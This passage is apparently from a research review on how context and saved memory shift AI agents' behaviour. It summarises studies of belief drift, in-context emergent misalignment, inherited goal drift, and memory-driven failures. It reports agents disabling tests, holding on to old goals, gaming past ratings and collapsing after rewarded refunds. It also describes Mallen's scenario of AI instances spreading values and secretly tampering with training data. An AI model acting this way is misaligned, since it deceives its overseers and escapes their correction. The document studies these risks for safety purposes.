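That success depended on seeing related examples together, for instance all the blue animals and then all the alligators. People also did better this way. In the original study, 47 of 58 participants solved the puzzle from grouped examples, compared with 36 of 60 from shuffled ones. Learning through weight updates worked better with shuffled examples, because a network trained on one group after another forgot the first. When Russin and colleagues rotated the grid so that no simple rule described it, in-context learning failed and the networks had to learn through weight updates instead.

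GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also did better with grouped examples, although Russin and colleagues tested them only in context because fine-tuning them was expensive. The small networks acquired this preference from training on grouped puzzles, so in-context learning won't always show it. Testers could check whether twenty notes about disabled tests affect an agent more when they are in one folder than when they are scattered through a repository. A test that shuffles its documents would miss any such difference.

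Russin and colleagues also found a trade-off between learning from context and retaining what was learned. When a network could solve a puzzle from its context, it made few errors, so its weights changed little and it remembered little once the context was gone. When the researchers blocked some of its attention to the examples, it learned more slowly but retained more. A system that learned from context and through weight updates at the same time would tend to store in its weights mainly what it could not solve from context.

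### Eight ways to update one model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares a wider range of methods, eight in total, under the same rules. It lets each method update Qwen3-8B, a small open model, after every stage in a series, and tests the model on earlier and later material. Two of the methods leave the weights alone and rewrite the model's prompt. GEPA has a model reflect on its mistakes and propose new instructions, then keeps the version that scores best. ACE maintains a playbook of written advice.

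Four methods retrain all the weights. SFT is ordinary fine-tuning, and SDFT adds a penalty for moving away from the model's previous answers. GRPO and SDPO are forms of reinforcement learning, and SDPO also keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. The other two compress what the model reads. Cartridges trains a small add-on for each stage, and In-place TTT adjusts a few weights for each input and then resets them.

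In the study's first setting, the model was given a sequence of unrelated tasks (using tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions). The second setting used four monthly snapshots of Wikipedia in which some facts had changed. In the third, the model had to predict from company filings from 2015 to 2020 whether the share price would rise.

| Methods | Unrelated tasks | Changed facts | Company filings |
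|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, ACE (prompts) | Quick gains, mostly lost at the next stage | Largest gains, but lower scores on unchanged facts | Worse on later years |
| SFT, SDFT (supervised) | SDFT ended at or above its starting score on all three | SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell by half | SDFT reached about 62% on later years; SFT stayed near chance |
| GRPO, SDPO (reinforcement learning) | SDPO ended above its starting score on two of the three | GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the starting model | GRPO got worse; SDPO held up on later years |
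| Cartridges, In-place TTT (compression) | Flat or falling | Little change | Cartridges stayed at 55–58%; In-place TTT averaged 46.9% |

GEPA's results on the unrelated tasks show how fast a context can change what a model does. GEPA raised performance on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the biology stage. The weights never changed, so the model had not forgotten anything in the usual sense. The gain disappeared because GEPA had rewritten the instructions that helped. Anyone who had kept the old prompt could have restored the gain by using it again.

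The results on Wikipedia are more worrying. On a scale from 0 to 1, GEPA's score on changed facts reached 0.24 by the third update, the highest of any method, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 after the first update to 0.26. The weights had not changed, so the new instructions must have interfered with the model's use of whatever the weights held about those facts. This modestly supports the middle version of the claim about unoverseen training, that a context's effects spread beyond its subject. Retraining with SDFT was no safer here, since its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

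A fourth setting, closer to the coding agent, required chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. On three-step chains, a playbook raised the success rate of the larger Qwen-32B from 32.4% to 46.5%, while fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful runs raised Qwen-8B's from zero to 40.0%. The comparison is uneven because the models and the sources of the advice differed, but text alone clearly improved the success rate. Success fell steeply on longer chains, and the fine-tuned model completed only 6.7% of those with ten steps.

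From results like these, the study concludes that prompts alone are insufficient in most settings and that models need "actual learning", meaning changes to the weights. This is a reasonable judgement about the capability of a model of this size. The results are weaker evidence about what a model absorbs just by reading, because in GEPA and ACE, software around the model repeatedly rewrites the prompt rather than only leaving text in the context. GEPA also keeps whichever version scores best, so some of what looks like learning is selection.

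### Whether the label matters

If training means changing a model's weights, then In-place TTT counts as training, because it updates the weights as the model reads, and GEPA doesn't count. Yet in this study In-place TTT hardly changed the model's scores, while GEPA changed them a lot, in both directions. A developer who used that definition to decide which method threatened the results of its safety tests would be misled.

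The objection that the weights never change is therefore weak as an argument about behaviour. By the theorem, a context can have exactly the same effect on any one output as an edit to the model. Only the objection's point about resets still holds.

The experiments show that it is unsafe to apply what researchers know about training to in-context learning, which weakens the main reason for calling it training. Given the same sentences, one of in-context learning and fine-tuning produced almost perfect answers, while the other produced almost no correct ones. Order also had opposite effects in the two. Even if de Wynter is right that in-context learning is a kind of learning, that would not make it the same kind as fine-tuning.

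To find out what the coding agent will do after four days of reading the company's repository, a developer therefore has to test it with the repository in its context. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on the repository and running the usual safety tests on the copy would keep the tests short. But the copy might learn the repository's style better than the agent does and still miss what the agent could infer from one line in the wiki about tests marked "slow".

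## How far behaviour moves within one context

Since 2025, several groups have measured a model's behaviour, given it something to read or do, and measured again with that material still in the context. Their results test the middle version of the claim about unoverseen training, which holds that contexts change behaviour a lot and that the changes spread beyond the subject of the data.

### Beliefs before and after a long session

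Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a task that filled up the context. They measured stated beliefs by having a model choose between two opposing statements. They also examined the models' behaviour. For example, a model with tools for running a border checkpoint had to admit or turn away an applicant with missing documents, and another model judged which side of the immigration question the first model's decision supported.

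In two tasks, another model argued with the one under test. In the debate task, models from different developers debated for ten rounds. In the persuasion task, one model tried to persuade the other with a set technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that might be unsafe to answer. In the other two tasks, nobody tried to persuade the model. It either read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched them on the web, and the questions came from a political survey. The table shows the percentage of answers and actions that changed sides.

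| Model | Debate: beliefs | Debate: actions | Reading: beliefs | Reading: actions | Research: beliefs | Research: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
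| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |

GPT-5's 54.7% is a large shift, and persuasion with facts raised it to 72.7%. But it doesn't mean that GPT-5 became misaligned on half the questions. Geng and colleagues picked questions on which the two debaters initially disagreed, so many were probably close calls. Some of the changes made GPT-5 more cautious, since Claude often refused the risky requests, which helped persuade GPT-5 that they might be harmful. A good opposing argument is also a respectable reason to change one's answer to a moral dilemma.

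The reading results are more relevant to the coding agent, because nobody was trying to persuade the model. Its beliefs shifted towards the politics of the text it read. They shifted less after research, and Geng and colleagues point out that research agents often keep only short excerpts and summaries, partly because of copyright. A coding agent, by contrast, opens the files themselves.

GPT-5 shifted by only 1.7% after research, so it evidently changed very few of its answers to the political questions by chance. Most of its 13.5% shift after reading must therefore be real. The figures for actions are harder to interpret, because in most models they are nearly the same after reading as after research, although reading had more effect on beliefs. This may be because the models' actions vary a good deal from run to run whatever they have read. Repeating the action tests in two fresh sessions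 would show how much.

Longer contexts had mixed effects. When one model tried to persuade another over two to ten rounds, the second model's stated beliefs changed early and then settled, while its actions kept changing. Geng and colleagues also varied the amount of reading from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. More reading generally produced more change with two conservative books, but with two progressive ones a model usually changed its answers early or not at all.

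They then tested which sentences were responsible. On ten of the survey topics, they blanked out the 200 sentences most relevant to each topic, and Grok 4 still changed its answer in 90% of tests on conservative texts. It also changed its answer in 90% of tests when it read only those 200 sentences. Either part of the text was therefore enough, although Geng and colleagues conclude that general framing matters more than specific information. If the surrounding text is also enough in a repository, deleting the notes about disabled tests might not remove their influence, because the code and commit messages around them could convey the same attitude.

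### Bad examples and unrelated questions

When a model's political opinions change after it reads a political book, the change is on the book's own subject, so emergent misalignment is a better test of whether effects spread. Researchers first saw it in fine-tuning, when models trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour began to give bad answers to unrelated questions. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Afonin and colleagues later produced the same effect through context alone and explained it as a conflict between staying safe and following the context. The contexts in that earlier work presented harmful answers as a pattern of responses and left the next response for the model to complete, so it was unclear whether harmful text would have the same effect if a model only read it.

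Liu and colleagues separated the two possibilities by keeping the harmful text the same and changing how they presented it. Each context contained eight pieces of bad advice about either risky investments or extreme sports. The advice appeared as examples of an assistant's answers in one version and as excerpts from documents to consult in the other. A preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered 64 questions, and another model scored the answers for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

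The examples produced misaligned answers 30.0 percentage points more often than the documents did for investments, and 31.6 points more often for sports. With the documents, the rate stayed below 1%. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten sets of advice in each field, and the gap ranged from 11 to 44 points. Some of the 64 questions were about money or danger, but on 35 that were not, the examples still led to misaligned answers about 30% of the time and the documents less than 2%. Human raters who did not know which version the model had read found the same gap. In one case, the model that had seen the examples advised a person who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off their social support to force themselves to adapt.

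In further tests, Liu and colleagues added an instruction to continue the style and attitude of the documents, and the rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 68.0%. The same instruction had no such effect when the advice in the documents was safe. The effect therefore required both bad behaviour in the context and something that presented it as behaviour to continue.

Even then, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap, of 10.9 points for investments, and Kimi K2.5 showed a weak effect only when the examples stated false beliefs. In Gemini, the gap for investments was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer contexts because the model refused more often. Refusals may have increased because a long list of reckless advice is easier to recognise as something to refuse. On the Bayesian account, the gap should instead grow as evidence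 steadily accumulates.

Liu and colleagues also tested bad advice placed either in the model's own earlier replies or in the results of tool calls, which supply most of a coding agent's text. Without an instruction to continue, the rate stayed below 5% in both cases. With that instruction, Gemini's rate rose by roughly 45 points in both cases. Grok's rate for investments reached 35.2% when the advice was in its own earlier replies but stayed below 2% when it came from a tool.

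These results give little reason to fear that a few dozen notes about disabled tests would make an agent misbehave in general. But companies often tell coding agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, which is an instruction to continue a pattern. Liu and colleagues did not test such an ordinary instruction, and it would be useful to know whether it has a similar effect when some of the conventions are bad.

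One experiment used a system that searches a collection of documents and gives the model what it finds. Harmful documents made up 26% of the results for investments and 46% for sports. When the system presented the results as evidence, 1.0% of answers about investments and 2.6% of answers about sports were unsafe. With an instruction to continue the pattern, these rates rose to 18.8% and 54.5%. On the full set of questions, the documents about investments led to misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time even with the instruction, which was not significantly different from zero. So a context can do much more harm on its own subject than on other subjects.

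The operator's instructions also made a large difference. A system message that labelled the material as untrusted evidence reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0 out of 105 in every case, in tests where an instruction hidden in a user's message had otherwise produced them 40 to 56% of the time. Liu and colleagues caution that they did not test the system message against attacks optimised to get past it.

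### Whether drift levels off

Small changes would matter a great deal if they added up over a long session. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that they usually do not. They measured how far a model strays from its user's goal by comparing its probabilities for the next token with those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model that received the same conversation. The difference at turn $t$, which they call the divergence $D_t$, is zero if the two models agree exactly. They describe its course with a recurrence:

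$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the systematic push from one turn to the next, $\eta_t$ is random variation, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of any reminder of the goal. If $g_t$ is positive when the divergence is low and negative when it is high, the divergence settles around an equilibrium, $D^*$. To estimate it, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the changes between turns:

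$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t, \qquad D^* = -\frac{a}{b}$$

If the equilibrium is 15 and $b$ is −0.5, half of any deviation disappears at each turn, so a divergence of 21 would fall on average to 18 and then to 16.5.

In one experiment, models had to rewrite a passage for eight turns under fixed rules, such as a formal tone and exactly three bullet points, while the user made requests that conflicted with the rules. In another, models played customers pursuing a goal in simulated conversations with an airline or a shop. The divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing. In the customer conversations, reminders at the fourth and seventh turns reduced it by 6 to 12% on average. A model also scored how well the customers stuck to their goals, and the average scores rose from between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 5 to between 3.3 and 3.4. Reminders did not always help. In the rewriting task, the estimated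 equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders.

The fitted lines are weaker evidence for an equilibrium than they look. Suppose the divergence at each turn is a random number with an average of 15, unrelated to the number before it. A lower number will usually follow a high one, so the line will slope downwards, with $b$ close to −1, even though nothing is pulling the divergence back. Without reminders, the values of $b$ for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 were −1.05 and −0.96. For these models, divergence seems to vary around a level set by the conversation, with little carried over from one turn to the next.

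For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, $b$ was −2.44. Taken literally, this means each deviation from the equilibrium is followed by one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, so the swings would keep growing. The more likely explanation is too little data, since eight turns contain only seven changes. In a run that short, even a quantity that wanders without limit tends to produce a negative slope.

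The experiments also used only fairly small open models, with 7 to 70 billion weights. Dongre and colleagues did not measure departures from intended values, which they distinguish from losing track of a user's goal. Drift may be stable at an unacceptable level. The simulated customers' scores were stable, but below 3 out of 5.

In *AMEL*, a larger study with more turns, Temkit (2026) had twelve models make yes-or-no judgements about whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. The models made each judgement either in a fresh context or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgements, in which the answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. The history shifted the probability of an answer by about five percentage points on average. It changed a model's most common answer in 15% of comparisons overall and 29% of those about code. Fifty earlier judgements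 had about the same effect as five.

The effect was roughly twice as large on items a model was already uncertain about. Its direction is less clear. Temkit reports a pull towards whichever answer dominated the history, and a stronger pull towards "no" than towards "yes". But by Temkit's definition, the negative score after a history of mostly "no" means the models answered "no" less often. When Temkit measured the probabilities directly in two small models, both kinds of history made "yes" more likely. One of the two, Llama 3.2 3B, also kept shifting between 5 and 50 turns, by 13 percentage points after a history of mostly "yes". Judging each item in a fresh context, as Temkit advises, would avoid the problem whichever way the answers moved.

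Some other effects do accumulate. *When Context Sticks* gave small transformers examples of a straight line followed by examples of a curve. The more straight-line examples a model saw first, the worse it predicted the curve, and each extra example of the curve reduced the error by less than the one before. The paper also describes an experiment by Coleman and colleagues in which a language model answered questions about a short story perfectly, but got only about 75% right when its context contained eight stories.

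These findings are compatible with Temkit's if behaviour depends on how much new material each turn brings. A sixth "no" adds little to the first five, but an eighth story introduces new people and places that the model can confuse with those in the other stories. A coding agent that opens different files all week is more like the model with eight stories, so Temkit's flat curve is a poor reason to expect the agent's behaviour to settle after the first few minutes.

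### Long conversations with people

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI gave no figures on how often this happened. Still, the statement is strong evidence that results from short exchanges do not always carry over to long ones, because OpenAI can see how its models behave in real use and had little to gain from admitting the problem.

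Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models answer questions both as the default assistant and as 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the models' internal activations. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the characters' average activations to those of the default assistant. A model's position along it shows how closely its internal state resembles that of the assistant its developer trained.

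Lu and colleagues then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with other models playing the users. The models stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Models further from the assistant end were more likely to comply with a harmful request, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B encouraged a user's growing conviction that they had discovered a new kind of mind, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried.

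The models' positions depended mostly on what the user had just written, even though the movement looks like gradual drift. The content of the latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its last reply. Similarly, each turn in Dongre and colleagues' data depended little on the one before. The movement can also reverse without a reset. After Lu and colleagues put Qwen into the role of a corrupt information broker, a series of ordinary practical questions brought it back to its normal range, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

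Behaviour may drift more in real conversations, because a user's next message depends on the model's last reply. A distressed user and an overly agreeable model can each cause the other to drift further, even if the model responds only to the latest message. Two models talking to each other can do the same. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites research in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. It also describes a theory that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever mode its training reinforced most. That would explain the anecdotes Herd mentions about models drifting into radical statements when they talk to each other.

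Developers have some ways to prevent this. When Lu and colleagues stopped a model's internal state from moving too far from the assistant end, harmful responses to requests that relied on role-play fell by nearly 60%, and scores on four ability tests did not drop. The models they tested were much less capable than the leading ones and were not trained in extended reasoning, so the effect on current products is uncertain.

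OpenAI has since reported progress through training. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the company's latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that further changes improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Without the starting rates, the last two percentages don't show how many failures remain.

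The same weakness appears when models work alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. So a model's tendency to drift depends partly on its training, and developers can reduce it before release if they test for it.

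### Agents that take over a drifting job

The experiments closest to the coding agent's situation give a model a goal and many steps in which to lose sight of it. Rauno Arike and colleagues designed one in *Technical Report* (2025), in which an agent runs an investment fund. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used it to test newer models. The agent's instructions were to maximise profit, while news items and messages from stakeholders pressed it to reduce emissions instead. The two goals required different investments. Menon and colleagues measured drift as

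$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{system}} - B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

where $B_{\text{system}}$ is the money in shares that suit the agent's instructions and $B_{\text{misaligned}}$ the money in shares that suit the other goal. When the agent has invested everything, this is simply the fraction of the fund in the wrong shares.

GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed almost no drift over 30 steps. This is good evidence against the idea that any agent will drift if the pressure lasts long enough.

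Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure when they started from the beginning, mostly made the drift worse. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning often identified the right goal without fully pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. All the models inherited the same run, so the results might differ with a different one.

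Some of this may be inertia or confusion. In a related test, models put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when it was told explicitly that the goal also applied to existing holdings. Similarly, an agent that takes over the company's codebase could write proper tests for new code but leave the old tests disabled because nobody told it to repair them.

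Another test is harder to explain this way. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, Menon and colleagues rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, so the record of their earlier actions outweighed their current instructions. With reasoning, Claude usually switched to the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

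When the operator's instructions contradicted a user's message, Qwen3-235B followed the operator more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but it was more prone to drift in several of the other tests. A quick test of whether a model obeys its operator would therefore not have predicted these results.

Drift in these experiments means departing from instructions, which is not always bad. Menon and colleagues also had agents manage an emergency room queue, with instructions to put insured patients first. The pressure was to treat the sickest first, so an agent that drifted behaved better by most people's standards. Menon and colleagues warn that an agent that sticks to its goal could pursue a bad one, or deceive people, over a long period.

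### Size, breadth and limits

The middle version's claim about size holds only in some contexts, and length is a poor predictor of which ones. Ten rounds of argument changed more than half of GPT-5's answers to contested questions, while 30 steps of pressure barely changed newer agents' investments. How a model interprets the text seems to matter more. Models moved furthest when an opponent argued with them, when the context presented bad answers as a pattern to continue, or when they took over a task that had already gone wrong. A developer who only makes the test contexts longer could miss all three effects.

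There is less evidence that a context changes behaviour broadly. Harmful text in a context can affect a model's answers on unrelated subjects, but this emergent misalignment appeared in only a few models and depended heavily on how the context presented the text. On current evidence, an agent that reads about disabled tests is much more likely to disable a test than to start lying to the engineers.

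None of these experiments found behaviour getting steadily worse without limit, which counts against the most alarming accounts of drift. But the experiments were short: Dongre and colleagues' conversations lasted about ten turns and Temkit's fifty, and the longest texts Geng and colleagues used would fill only about a tenth of a current Claude model's context. An agent that works for four days could far exceed all of these lengths.

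Models differ widely, but not in a consistent order. GPT-5 was the easiest model to talk out of its answers, while its close relatives GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 were the best at recovering a lost goal. Claude Sonnet 4 was much harder to persuade than GPT-5, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 struggled after taking over from a weaker agent. Less movement is also not always better, because models in the context-flip study often stuck to a safety rule after new facts had made it harmful. A single score for resistance to drift would therefore be a poor guide to how a particular model will behave in a particular job. A more informative evaluation of the coding agent would start it halfway through the work, with a history in which another agent has disabled several tests, and check whether it turns them back on.

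## What happens when systems keep what they learned

A reset discards whatever a model has picked up during a session, which is the main safety advantage of leaving the weights alone. Many products now deliberately work around the reset by saving text from one session and putting it into the context of a later one. An agent that learned to disable failing tests on one job can then begin the next with that habit written in its notes. Its weights have not changed, but the session no longer starts from the state the developer tested.

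### How text memory works

Most systems with persistent memory store ordinary text. Sometimes the user decides what to save, by asking the assistant to remember something. Sometimes the model decides, by writing a note while it works, and some products run a separate process that goes through old conversations and extracts whatever looks useful. When a new session starts, the software either loads the saved text straight into the context or searches it for passages related to the user's request. The model then processes those passages like any other text. For session $n$,

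$$y_n \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid m_n, x_n), \qquad m_{n+1} = U(m_n, x_n, y_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is what the user and the tools supply, $y_n$ is the model's output, $m_n$ is the saved text, and $U$ is the procedure that updates it. The model is still a fixed function because its weights θ are the same in every session, but the system as a whole changes as $m_n$ changes. The model often carries out much of $U$ itself.

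Saved text piles up, so many systems summarise it, and a summary can contain claims that nobody made. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an office assistant. One email set employee A's severance payment at £15,000 and another set employee B's at £25,000. The system stored this as payments of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When employee C asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

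If each round of summarising starts from the last summary instead of the original messages, such errors can build up. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this semantic drift and proposes measuring it by comparing the current memory with a record of the original facts, which requires keeping that record.

### What current products keep

According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, carries knowledge between sessions in two ways. People write standing instructions in CLAUDE.md files, which a team can share along with its code. Claude also writes notes for itself through a feature called auto memory, which is on by default. It saves what it judges would be useful in a future conversation, such as build commands, lessons from debugging and the user's habits.

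ChatGPT's memory has become more automatic. OpenAI's *Dreaming* says that from April 2024 it could save individual facts, mostly when a user asked. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reviews past chats and decides what to remember without being asked. In June 2026 it began rolling out a new memory system built on this process, which can, for example, update a note about a user's planned July trip to Singapore to say that they went. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from October 2026, says memory may also draw on a user's files and on connected apps such as Gmail.

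| Memory | Who writes it | How it reaches a new session | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: CLAUDE.md | People, or Claude on request | In full at the start; files in subfolders when Claude works there | All of it, as plain text |
| Claude Code: auto memory | Claude | First 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index; other notes when needed | All of it, as plain text |
| ChatGPT: saved memories | ChatGPT, on request or on its own initiative | When relevant to the request | A list of items |
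| ChatGPT: dreaming | A background process | When relevant to the request | A summary that may omit details |

Claude Code's /init command reads a repository and writes a first CLAUDE.md, including test instructions and any conventions it finds. At the company whose engineers disable failing tests, it might condense dozens of scattered notes about disabled tests into a single line on how the project handles test failures. Every colleague's agent would then read that line as an instruction at the start of every session. This would matter because, in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, bad examples did far more harm when the context also told the model to continue the pattern. Nobody seems to have measured how often /init condenses notes in this way.

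A saved rule against disabling tests would help, but Anthropic warns that Claude treats these files as context, not as enforced settings. If two instructions conflict, Claude may follow either. To guarantee that an action is blocked, the company using Claude has to write a hook, a script that runs regardless of what the model decides.

### How a rare change becomes a common one

Suppose that each session has a 0.1% chance of producing some harmful change in behaviour. With resets, the change ends with the session, so 0.1% of sessions are affected. Now suppose that the software saves the change and nobody ever removes it. Session $n$ escapes only if none of the first $n$ sessions produced the change, so the chance that it is affected is

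$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

The probability that the thousandth session is affected is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. On average, about 368 of the first thousand sessions are affected, compared with one under resets. The chance of a new problem starting in any given session is the same in both cases.

Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, because people do sometimes notice a bad note and delete it. Let $p$ be the chance that a session produces the change and $r$ the chance, after each affected session, that somebody removes it. In the long run, the share of affected sessions settles at

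$$\frac{p}{p + r - pr}$$

If $r$ is 1, as with a reset, this equals $p$. With $p$ at 0.1%, a removal rate of 10% gives 1% of sessions affected, and a removal rate of 1% gives 9%. Speeding up removal therefore helps about as much as making the original mistake rarer, and may well be easier.

The calculation assumes that a saved change affects every later session. If the software retrieves the note in only one session in ten, the chance for the thousandth session falls to about 6%. The calculation also leaves out the helpful notes a system saves. An engineer who tells the agent once to repair failing tests may never have to say so again. Whether memory makes an agent safer over time depends on whether helpful or harmful notes accumulate faster, which this calculation can't show.

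### Herd's argument that memory changes alignment

When Seth Herd wrote *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* in April 2025, Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory, but expected such agents for economic reasons. A person who can't form new memories can do simple office work from written instructions, but most jobs have subtleties that a worker has to learn while working. An agent that could remember where to file a report, or which two fields people tend to mix up, would be worth much more than one that had to find out every time.

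Herd argues that the same ability lets an agent keep beliefs that change how it applies its values, such as the conclusion that AIs count as people. Herd compares this to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. An agent could also learn how to hide its actions. Herd would like to prevent such learning but doubts that anyone can separate it neatly from the learning that makes agents useful.

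The economic half of the argument has held up well, since Claude Code now writes its own notes by default, but the alignment half is still mostly conjecture. Herd's main example involving memory is the "Nova" phenomenon, in which a chatbot claims to be self-aware and to want to survive. Some people suspect ChatGPT's memory feature makes this possible, but Herd calls the evidence noisy and did not try to reproduce it.

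A system can also store a belief without acting on it. In every session, a note that AIs are people competes with what the model learned in training, and the models that Choi and Kwon tested often followed a trained safety rule even when the context gave them a good reason not to. Memory lets such a note affect many more sessions, but that matters little if its effect in each one is close to zero.

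### Conclusions that persist and values that spread

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the 2026 post by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, describes how stored beliefs could build on one another. An agent instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these aims conflict, and it may conclude that one aim outranks the others. That conclusion disappears when the chat ends unless the agent can save it to memory. If it can, the next session can start from the conclusion instead of from the original instructions. If many copies of the agent share one memory, the conclusion reaches all of them.

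Subramani and colleagues expect an agent to have other reasons for such reflection too. It will meet new situations in which people's wishes are unclear. It may also revise its picture of the world, as the philosopher Derek Parfit did when he came to think that personal identity involves nothing beyond psychological continuity. He inferred that it makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future but not about other people's. Some developers encourage reflection deliberately. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its values and endorse them.

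Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers doubt agents will question their top-level goals at all. An agent can think hard about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. The sequel, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, suggests testing this by training a model to pursue different goals in different contexts, then putting it in a situation where all of them apply at once. Until somebody runs this test on agents that keep their conclusions, nobody knows how far those conclusions would depart from the original goals, or whether the change would be for the worse.

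In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (May 2025), Alex Mallen argues that values aimed at long-term influence have an advantage in spreading. An instance that holds them has a motive to write notes that persuade later instances to adopt them, while an instance that only wants to finish its task does not. In Mallen's example, an AI that occasionally objects to how its laboratory treats AIs leaves a note about it for future instances. The concern becomes steadily more common among them, until one secretly tampers with the next model's training data.

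The argument depends on $R$, the average number of later sessions to which each session holding some value passes it on. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten sessions hold the value now. If $R$ is 1.1, almost 1,200 sessions will hold it after fifty rounds. If $R$ is 0.9, it will almost certainly have died out. A value too rare at release for any audit to find can therefore still take over. But a modest amount of review might push $R$ below 1, and useful notes about build commands will be competing for the same space.

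Mallen calls the risk speculative and had seen no clear example of it. The nearest observed case is the "spiral personas" that Adele Lopez documented, which Subramani and colleagues cite. Chatbots adopt these characters in long conversations and, in character, tend to persuade users to invoke the personas in other chats and to share prompts that bring them back. So something like Mallen's process does happen, though it relies on users to spread the personas between chats.

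### What experiments on memory have found

Experiments on agents with memory have found many failures, most of them more mundane than those Herd and Mallen describe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the time without the strategies in its context and 54.4% of the time with them. The share of requests that led to a successful attack rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

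Nothing in the process was meant to teach the agent to accept harmful requests. The strategies may have made every request look like one more problem to solve. But the experiment compared an agent with notes to an agent without any, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the lessons in the notes and how much from having any long set of coding advice in the context.

Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, hand-written memories of past cases and the ratings they had earned. In 71.8% of tests on average, the models repeated what had scored well before instead of doing what the user or the business needed. They never did so without the memories. One medical agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a user who had been shot. Because the researchers wrote the memories, these tests show what such a memory can do, but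 not how often agents acquire one. In a separate simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent built up its own memory. It behaved well until it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. That simulation used one model and only ten test questions at a time.

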